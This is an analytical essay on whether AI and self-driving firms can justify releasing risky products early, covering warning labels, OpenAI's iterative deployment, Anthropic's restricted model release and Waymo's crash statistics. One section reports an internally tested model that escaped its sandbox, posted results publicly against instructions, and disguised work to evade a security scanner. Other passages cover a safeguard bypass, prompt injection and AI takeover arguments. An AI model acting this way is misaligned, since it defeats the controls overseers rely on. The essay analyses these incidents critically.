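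A warning can work if it interrupts people at the right moment. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings in ordinary use. Chrome users ignored about 70% of the warnings that a site's encryption might not be trustworthy, but Firefox users ignored only about a third. Users of both browsers ignored a quarter or fewer of the warnings about malicious software and fake sites. These differences suggest that people do not routinely ignore warnings, and that wording, design and the number of false alarms strongly affect whether they do.

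The closest evidence on language models comes from *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The doubt in this experiment appeared in the answers themselves, whereas "research preview" describes the whole product, and a user may see it once and forget it.

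A warning label can fail to reach even users who are trained to read documents and have a good deal to lose. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and told the judge that he had not known its content could be false. OpenAI had disclosed this fault on the day it released ChatGPT, but the disclosure had not reached him. He was partly to blame, because he had a professional duty to check his citations.

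### When a label informs and when it excuses

A label informs people only if it would have been different had the product been different. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Someone who sees a label should revise the odds that a product is dangerous as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{label if dangerous})}{P(\text{label if safe})}$$

If firms put "preview" on dangerous and safe products equally often, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the label shouldn't change a reader's estimate of the risk. In practice the ratio is probably close to 1. Gmail was a reliable mail service that carried the word "beta" for five years, while individual subscribers received Dots without it. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is no more informative, because it is true of every language model released. Anthropic's 11.2% figure was informative because a safer extension would have had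 a lower one.

Even an informative label protects only those who can act on it. Readers warned about invented references can check them. A warning about hidden instructions is less useful because users can't see the instructions, though they can keep the agent away from their bank accounts. A label is nearly useless against sycophancy, and a firm that releases a sycophantic model can't fairly say it warned its users. The firm has to find the fault itself or limit how many people are exposed to it.

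A label becomes an excuse when a firm uses it to justify a failure that the firm had not described or that users could not have caught. Firms can often avoid this with little effort because they already have the measurements. OpenAI could tell each new user of Dots, on the screen where they connect their email, that in a demanding test the agent overstepped its instructions in about one run in five after a dozen tasks. Some users would still connect everything, while others would start with just a calendar.

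## The argument that release teaches what tests cannot

With a better label on Dots, OpenAI could tell users what it had already measured. But its usual reason for releasing systems early is to find failures that it hasn't measured and doubts it could find on its own. It calls this policy iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI systems to learn from their use and let society adapt. Microsoft gave a similar reason for its Bing preview, and Anthropic for its browser extension, but OpenAI has defended the idea for longer and in more detail.

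### OpenAI's case from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 OpenAI wrote that deploying its models had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. For example, the company had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because people behind earlier disinformation campaigns had written long misleading articles. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger.

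By February 2023, OpenAI was applying the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one. Releasing weaker versions first would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations and let people work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI added that if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted, it would change its plans significantly. Two months later, *Our approach to AI safety* said that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

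OpenAI restated the policy in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that in such a world a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out. He also wrote that it was not the company's only safety strategy, and that at times OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

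Altman had been blunter in October 2025, telling the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, "I expect some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology" (transcript, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building*). He added that this had happened with earlier technologies too, and that society would develop guardrails. He also thought that very careful safety testing was probably worthwhile only for extremely superhuman models.

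Altman was nearly sure that something would go wrong with AI, but he was talking about AI in general and did not say what would go wrong, so his remark does not make the harm from any particular release an expected failure. Still, a company whose chief executive expects something to go wrong can't treat the first serious harm as a surprise.

OpenAI's argument has five premises:

- Laboratory tests miss important failures.
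- Public use reveals them.
- The firm notices these failures and fixes them before its next step.
- Early harms are small, and people can recover from them.
- Society adapts in the meantime.

### What the public adds

The best recent evidence that tests miss important failures comes from a model that the public could not use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company gave only to a limited number of its own staff, under monitoring. When it hit a restriction, it often kept trying to get around it, whereas earlier models had usually stopped. In one case it broke out of the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet and posted its results on a public website, though it had been told to post them only to an internal channel. In another, it disguised part of its work to get past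 a security scanner. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught any of this behavior.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions and can halt the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion since.

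OpenAI presented the episode as support for iterative deployment, and it shows that tests are not enough. But it is poor support for a public release, because the company's own staff found the failures. OpenAI also learned its lesson about GPT-3's long answers from a pilot with only a few customers.

Defenders of public release therefore have to explain what the public adds to a smaller group of testers. One answer is that more users expose rarer faults, since a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations will rarely appear among a thousand testers. Another is that the public uses a product in more varied ways. Altman said in the same interview that some people were using Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make funny clips of their friends for group chats, which the company had not planned for. OpenAI learned from this that it needed a different way to charge for videos. Much of what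 firms learn from a release is unrelated to safety, and those lessons can't justify a risk to other people.

### What a known failure can still teach

Information theory offers a way to measure how much anyone learns from the bare fact that something happened. If an event had probability $p$, its occurrence carries

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} \text{ bits}$$

of information. A fair coin toss carries one bit. An expected failure is by definition more likely than not, so its occurrence carries less than one bit. In the example of the allergy app, the chance of at least one reaction was about 95%, and the news that one had occurred would carry 0.07 bits. If the whole beta had passed without a reaction, the firm would have learned much more, about 4.3 bits, because that would have suggested that its forecast was wrong.

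A firm can't justify allowing a known kind of failure by saying it needed to find out whether the failure exists. It can still learn from real use how often the failure occurs, in what circumstances, and which remedies work. Anthropic had good reasons of this kind to pilot its browser extension, because its tests could not show how often ordinary browsing would expose users to prompt injection, or whether people would put up with the defences.

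However, a firm needs many injuries to estimate a failure rate precisely from injuries alone. If it counts $k$ independent failures, the typical error in its estimate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate. With the three reactions expected in the allergy example, the error is nearly 60%. Reducing it to 10% would take a hundred reactions. The firm would do far better to count near misses, such as dishes that the app wrongly cleared but a waiter caught, because they are more common than injuries.

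Many firms probably don't act on a risk until someone gets hurt, and a defender might cite this as a reason for public release. Uber had planned some of its repairs before the fatal crash in Tempe, but it made most of them in the nine months afterwards. But Uber learned from that death to take its own information seriously, and a firm can't justify exposing the public to a risk on the grounds that its managers ignore their engineers.

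### A model of the choice

Whether the lessons of a public release are worth the harm depends on what else the firm could have done. Let a public release cost $H$ in harm and teach lessons worth $L$, measured on the same scale. Let a narrower test cost $h$ and teach a share $s$ of those lessons. The public release is worth $L-H$ and the narrower test $sL-h$, so the public release wins only if

$$(1-s)L > H-h$$

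Justifying a release this way means weighing the value of what an organization can learn only from public use against the extra harm of learning it that way.

Suppose that $L=100$, $s=0.8$, $H=30$ and $h=5$. The lessons of a public release are then worth more than three times the harm, so a firm could truthfully say that the lessons outweighed it. But the narrower test would have been the better choice. Its net value is 75, compared with 70 for the release, because the release adds lessons worth 20 but also adds 25 in harm.

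With these values, the narrower test is better whenever it yields more than 75% of the lessons. A failure of a known kind leaves less to learn. If that lowers $L$ to 60 and the harms stay the same, the narrower test is better when it yields more than about 58% of the lessons.

A firm can also do both, starting with the narrower test and fixing what it finds. Suppose the fixes cut the harm of the later public release from 30 to 12. The firm still learns everything, worth 100, and subtracting 12 for the release and 5 for the narrower test leaves 83, better than either option alone. Staged rollouts follow this logic, as do drug trials that begin with very small doses. Going public immediately would be better only if the delay did more than 13 in harm, for example because people urgently needed the product.

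Firms can't quantify most of this, and $s$ is especially hard to estimate before a test. But the model shows what a firm has to argue. In its texts, OpenAI mostly argues that $L$ is large, while the choice between a public and a limited release depends at least as much on $s$.

### Whether the lesson reaches the next model

In the model, the firm also gets the full value of every lesson. In practice, it gets that value only if it notices the failure and acts on it. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. Some failures don't generate complaints, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update, which many users liked. Having a thousand times as many users may also produce a thousand times as many failures, but it doesn't give the firm more staff to read the reports.

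The lesson from one release must also apply to the next system. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from earlier ones, and Trager was not convinced that each would have much the same impact as the last.

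OpenAI's experience with the long-running model supports him. Its earlier models gave up when they reached a restriction, so the company could have watched them for years without learning that their successor would break through one. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Trager's point also creates a problem for developers who hold models back. If a developer keeps three generations to itself and releases the fourth, the public has to deal with the whole jump at once. Only the developer's own staff can learn from each generation.

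### Failures that allow no second try

Learning from a failure does the most good when people can undo the damage. OpenAI's claim in 2023 that the stakes were "relatively low" was reasonable for most of what chatbots did then, but less accurate when applied to everyone the company's products affected. "Recoverable" often means recoverable for the firm. Uber, for example, resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash in Tempe that killed Elaine Herzberg.

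Information is also hard to take back. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results online, the company quickly closed the post, but others working on the same public benchmark had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. The leak did no harm, and arguably some good, but if the model had published something dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

The most serious objection concerns failures that would leave nobody alive to learn from them. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, though it represents only its author's views. In AI forecasting, progress is continuous if it follows the trend from past data, even if that trend is fast. OpenAI expected AI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and eventually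 to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. The MIRI response argues that being able to predict such changes would not make them safe.

OpenAI had also written that it treats safety as a science and learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The MIRI piece argues that science does not require running an experiment that would probably kill everyone, and that people can reason from what they already know, such as how other species fared when humans arrived. It compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with old advertisements in which tobacco and oil companies played down the evidence against their products. The comparison is only partly fair, because the tobacco companies were disputing measurements that others had made, while OpenAI cites uncertainty as a reason to keep measuring, though also as a reason to keep releasing.

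Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, put the underlying claim starkly in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Space probes are a milder example, because NASA can't repair a lost probe but can use the lesson on the next one. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* recounts the loss of NASA's $813 million Mars Observer, which went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that leaked fuel vapours had built up in the feed lines during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

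In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that if this cycle works for AI, humanity will probably survive. He concluded that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly those in which the cycle breaks down, and that people who want to reduce that risk should concentrate on them. He did not argue that the cycle is useless or even that it will probably fail. But his argument does limit what OpenAI can infer from its record, because a long list of failures that the company found and fixed reveals little about failures it could not find or fix.

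The best-known reply comes from Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. A comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes his complaint that Yudkowsky blurs two claims. Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He expects them to learn a lot by trial and error before the critical try. A comment on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, makes a related point. The commenter thought that three years of working with AI close to human level, before it became obviously superintelligent, would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely.

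Christiano's reply seems right to me as an account of how people learn, but it defends experiments, and most experiments can be run without the public.

 A developer can learn a great deal from staff, paid testers and small groups of customers, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

An irreparable failure is easy to add to the model. Suppose a public release carries a chance $c$ of a failure costing $K$ that nobody can repair, and the narrower test avoids it. The public release then wins only if

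$$(1-s)L > H-h+cK$$

If $K$ is a million on the scale where the lessons are worth 100, a chance of one in 10,000 adds 100 to the right side. The public release would then be the worse choice even if the firm learned nothing from the narrower test. A defender can answer that the lessons might help prevent a catastrophe, which would make $L$ far larger than 100. That is possible, but the firm would have to name the lesson and explain why it needs a public release to learn it.

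OpenAI accepts part of this, writing in 2025 that some future risks might be unacceptable even given the benefits, in which case it might restrict a model to trusted users or secure settings. The remaining dispute is over when a model becomes that dangerous and who decides. The MIRI piece argues that nobody knows where the threshold is, and that a company building a system it can't reliably control should have to prove the system is safe.

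### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI and one of its former employees have also argued over who bears the burden of proof in the case of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs but then often drifted into gibberish. OpenAI withheld the full model at first because it feared misuse. It gave a few news outlets a limited demonstration, then released a partial version, and released the full model some months later. Many academic researchers thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

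In March 2025 OpenAI described its approach to releasing GPT-2 as "outsized caution", which it had thought appropriate when it expected AGI to arrive in a leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2 and was first author of OpenAI's 2022 account of its lessons. Nolan reports that Brundage wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was fully consistent with iterative deployment. He added that none of its caution had depended on AGI arriving suddenly. He was more worried about the attitude he saw behind the new account, in which concerns are treated as alarmist and a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to act on them, "otherwise, just keep shipping".

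A year later Altman partly conceded the history, writing that the worry about GPT-2 had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, though he still called the worry "obviously in retrospect" misplaced. OpenAI was still right to be cautious, because it did not know in February 2019 how people would use GPT-2, and the staged release meant only some months of delay.

Judging caution this way risks rationalization. As with Uber's norm on bold bets, no result would count against going faster, because a harmful release would be treated as a lesson and a harmless one as proof that the caution was unnecessary. OpenAI has behaved better than that, pausing its long-running model when the evidence turned bad and postponing GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

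Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI was engaged in "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry would be allowed to do this. He overstated the contrast with other industries, since Uber had experimented on the public in Tempe under hardly any rules. But he was right that a gradual rollout may expose people to dangerous behaviour before the developer has dealt with it.

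### What limited access taught Anthropic

Anthropic tried limited access on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced on April 7, 2026, that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic did not plan to release this model to the public. It wanted to develop better safeguards for later models and try them first on a less dangerous one. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction, though he had harshly criticized the company's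 browser extension.

The partners learned a lot quickly. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use. Of the 1,752 apparently serious flaws that security firms or Anthropic had checked, 90.6% were real. Fixing flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws, and the count probably missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

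Learning that patching was the bottleneck did not require giving attackers the model. The value of $s$ was high for questions about what the model could do and whether defenders could keep up, but low for how well safeguards would stand up to strangers, because vetted security teams had little reason to attack them. Anthropic used other narrow tests for the safeguards. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

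On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that separate AI systems, called classifiers, screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient.

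On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed. A week later, it called them robust enough for a general release. This may be partly because it had struggled to make safeguards both strong and precise, and settled for strong ones that also blocked many harmless requests. But Anthropic had not published a numerical threshold for the safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether it met its standard or relaxed it.

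Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

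The bypass was a known kind of failure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* notes that the company had warned at launch that narrow bypasses were likely. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could write the same demonstration. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Most of these facts come from Anthropic, which had an interest in minimizing the bypass, though government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

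Anthropic thus learned one specific technique and its remedy from the public release, but it probably could have learned them privately. Researchers at a large company whose cloud division was already a Glasswing partner found the technique, and Anthropic could have asked such researchers to attack the finished safeguards a few weeks earlier. It has since promised government testers earlier access to both its models and their safeguards. Anthropic also learned from the release that a government might shut down a model over a narrow bypass, and it could hardly have learned this from a private test. The industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

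### The risks of secrecy

OpenAI's strongest arguments for release are about the problems with limiting access. People who have never used a technology find it hard to say what rules it needs, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that firsthand experience had brought more people into the debate. Altman fears that limited access could leave a handful of companies in control of the most powerful AI. Secrecy also makes a company the only judge of its own model. Limiting access doesn't fully contain the danger either, since OpenAI's long-running model reached the public internet while only staff could use it.

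Project Glasswing had about 200 partners by June, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Everyone outside the programme, including the institutions of entire countries, had to prepare for those models without access to one. When Fable 5 returned, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Mythos 5 was still available only to a group of US organizations, and that it was unclear whether the EU would join.

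These are good reasons not to keep a powerful model secret and then release it suddenly, but weaker reasons to give it to everyone at once, because access does not guarantee that people can adapt in time. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. A maintainer who received 20 such reports and fixed them one at a time would need 40 weeks, and rivals might well have models that could exploit the remaining flaws before the work was finished. Altman said in his interview that societies are far more adaptable than people think, but OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* considers a future in which superintelligence spreads at unprecedented speed and allows that society might struggle to adapt in the "normal way". Ordinary regulation might not achieve much either, so the company would probably need to work closely with several governments.

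A developer can also warn the public without releasing the model. Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do on the day it restricted access, so software companies had warning. It has since kept access to the less restricted versions limited, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that only a small set of vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.1. In October 2026 the company opened three tiers of access to security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work.

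## The argument that early harm prevents greater harm later

A firm can also defend an early release by pointing to the harm it will prevent. Makers of self-driving cars are best placed to make this argument, because human drivers kill so many people that even a modest improvement could save thousands of lives a year.

At a technology conference in San Francisco in October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, whether society would accept a death that a robot might have caused. The interviewer asked her to suppose that self-driving taxis had lowered the overall rate of traffic deaths, but that a Waymo car had been directly involved in a fatal crash. "I think that society will," she replied, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that people at Waymo say "when" such a crash will happen,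 not "whether", and plan for it.

The headlines made her sound more casual than she was. Futurism's *Waymo CEO Says Society Is Ready* also quotes her as saying that the company really worries about those days. She said the challenge was making sure society held companies to a high enough safety bar. Waymo publishes its crash record, and she thought a company that was not open about its own crashes had not earned the right to try to make the roads safer. She also said Waymo slows its expansion "all the time" to fix problems, such as cars blocking emergency vehicles.

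Mawakana speaks of "when" a fatal crash will happen, so it is an expected failure for Waymo. Her prediction that society will accept it does not justify it, since societies have accepted many things they should not have. If there is a justification, it is that fewer people would die overall, which the interviewer assumed.

### The case against waiting

The argument starts with the deaths that human drivers cause. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Proponents argue that automated cars will eventually kill fewer people per mile and that releasing them sooner will bring that day closer, so delay means more deaths. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from the nonprofit research institution RAND, concluded that it seems sensible to allow the cars once they are safer than the average human driver.

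A year later two RAND researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, tried to count the lives at stake in a report called *The Enemy of Good*. They modelled 500 possible futures, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
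| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early self-driving cars start out mediocre but learn from the miles they drive, and in this scenario they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Releasing them early also gives them a head start, which matters because people take decades to replace their cars. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures, and in most of them it saved more in the short term too.

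The totals depend on the researchers' assumptions. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) state that their model does not predict how fast self-driving cars will spread or improve. The user supplies those figures, and the model calculates the deaths from them. Waiting did about as well as releasing the cars early only when they improved quickly without wide use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company and said that he had no influence on the work.

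Even if the model's assumptions are correct, it does not support releasing a car that is more dangerous than the average driver, because its early cars are already safer than that when they go on sale. It also compares releasing now with waiting 20 years, so a firm deciding whether to test for another six months can't claim that the delay would lose the 520,000 lives that separate the two scenarios.

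The early benefit is small as well. If automated cars 10% safer than average had driven 1% of American miles in 2016, those miles would have led to about 333 deaths, compared with about 370 with human drivers. Nearly all the lives saved in RAND's total come later, from cars that have become much better and much more common.

### How many miles it takes to know

A rule that lets cars onto the road once they are 10% safer requires a way to measure their safety. Kalra and Paddock had calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much driving this would take. They started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ rule for tests with no failures, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death just to show that it was no worse.

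Showing that a car is better takes far longer. Let $H$ be the human death rate per mile, $\lambda$ the car's true rate and $n$ the miles driven. The fleet should have about $n\lambda$ deaths, which is $n(H-\lambda)$ fewer than human drivers would have had. Chance alone typically moves the count by about $\sqrt{n\lambda}$. To rule out luck at the 95% level, the shortfall has to be at least 1.645 times as large as that, which gives

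$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

For a car that is 20% safer, $\lambda$ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and the difference is 0.218, so the formula gives about 5 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 225 years to cover that distance. Even then, the test would have only a 50% chance of showing that the car is safer. Raising the chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles.

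The same formula gives 22 billion miles for a car that is 10% safer. One of RAND's two studies favours release at a threshold that, according to the other, nobody could verify by test driving. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that researchers still needed a way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

A large safety advantage is much easier to prove. Over 435 million miles, human drivers would have about 4.7 deaths at the national rate, so a fleet with one death or none would be safer by a statistically significant margin. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a 92% chance of achieving that result.

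### Waymo's record

Waymo is now approaching such distances. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and they were adding about 50 million a quarter. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
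| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The figure for serious injuries comes from about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could have affected the figure, but the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of zero would barely be statistically significant.

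If Waymo's cars reduce deaths by as much as they reduce serious injuries, they will have one death per 1.8 billion miles. Even if the fleet stopped growing, it would then be more likely than not to have a fatal crash within about six and a half years, so Mawakana was right to say "when".

Waymo's own researchers developed these comparisons and published them in peer-reviewed journals. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), their study of the first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. A later study of 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

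Critics have asked whether the human benchmark is fair, since it includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. Kalra and Paddock noted that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing 41% of serious human crashes from the benchmark would reduce Waymo's 95% advantage only to about 91%. To account for older cars, the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for the newest human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 90% fewer claims for Waymo than for the newest cars, and 92% fewer than for all drivers.

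Another doubt concerns unreported crashes. Waymo raised the human injury figure to account for a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and it admits that this share may differ between cities. Without that correction, its 82% advantage would be about 74%, and no reasonable adjustment of this kind would eliminate it.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the federal reports on 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. Because companies must report even trivial bumps, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of the crashes that met this standard involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles,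 a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers.

That judgement was subjective, and the results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure might reflect inconsistencies in what counts as a reportable crash. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". According to Quartz (2026), one limit is that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

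The most important limit is that the evidence covers only one company. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other operator published adequate mileage data, and federal rules do not require them to. A firm with a poor record has reason to keep its mileage private. Other companies therefore can't use Waymo's results to claim that their own automated cars are safer than people.

### Deaths, recalls and school buses

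No investigator appears to have attributed a death to an error by a Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any highly automated car in the federal reports they studied. A man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a collision that involved a Waymo, but police said another car hit him first and caused him to hit the Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

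Waymo's cars do make dangerous mistakes. The company issued a recall after one drove onto a flooded road and the water swept it away (McDowell, 2026). In October 2025, federal officials began investigating reports that its cars were not stopping for school buses. The NTSB, which had investigated Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, opened an inquiry in 2026 after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

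Waymo's record is strong evidence about collisions, but crash rates are a poor guide to such faults. A car that passes a stopped school bus does not appear in the crash figures unless it hits someone. A patient who dies because a robotaxi delayed the ambulance would not appear in them either.

### Whether early release speeds up the benefit

A self-driving car's later safety record does not show that its testing was safe. Waymo's figures leave out supervised testing, which accounted for 25 of its 89 reportable crashes in the IIHS study. Uber's test cars seem to have crashed much more often than human drivers do. Robbie Miller, the manager who warned Uber's executives, wrote that its cars hit something every 15,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock's highest estimate for human drivers, which includes unreported crashes, is one crash in about 260,000 miles. Miller may have counted scrapes that no human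 driver would call a crash, but his figure implies a crash rate about 17 times higher.

Someone could still defend a dangerous test phase as an investment. Let $B$ be the number of lives a mature fleet would save each year, $S$ the number of years by which early release brings that fleet forward, and $E$ the extra deaths that the unfinished cars cause. Suppose also that there is a chance $q$ of a public backlash that delays the technology by $D$ years. Early release then saves lives overall only if

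$$(S-qD)\,B > E$$

A hypothetical mature fleet of self-driving cars would save 20,000 lives a year, or about 55 a day. A test fleet that drives 10 million miles at twice the human death rate should cause about 0.1 extra deaths, far fewer than the number of lives saved if testing brings the mature fleet forward by a single day. With numbers like these, the argument would excuse testing far more reckless than Uber's. A firm that relied on it alone would have little reason to protect the public, other than to avoid bad publicity.

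That risk can be large, however. Consumer Watchdog quotes Groves as warning that if early deaths caught the public unprepared, "maybe the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years". A 5% chance of such a freeze amounts to an expected delay of one year, so early release would have to bring the mature fleet forward by more than a year to make up for it. Kalra took the point seriously and said the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

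The record so far suggests that a backlash hurts the firm more than the technology. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. One was Uber's in Tempe in 2018. In the other, in 2023, a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Yet Waymo opened its service in Phoenix two years after the Tempe crash, and it has driven most of its driverless miles since the Cruise crash. Waymo might have grown faster without the crashes, but they did not halt the industry for decades.

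Waymo's history is harder to reconcile with the claim that wide release makes the cars safe. After 7.1 million driverless miles, its cars already had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. After 38 times that distance, the reduction was 82%. Its advantage in serious injuries grew more, from 85% at 56.7 million miles (eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*) to 92% at about 170 million (Waymo's later update) and 94% at 220 million (Waymo's June analysis, 2026). But these figures come from so few crashes that part of the trend may be chance. The company also moved into new cities, which could have hidden some improvement.

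Most of the safety advantage, then, existed before the cars were common. Waymo had developed it through years of testing, much of it on public roads with trained people at the wheel, which is close to the route Kalra and Groves had thought implausible. Waymo needed public roads to improve the cars, but could do so without putting them on sale to millions of people while they were only slightly better than human drivers.

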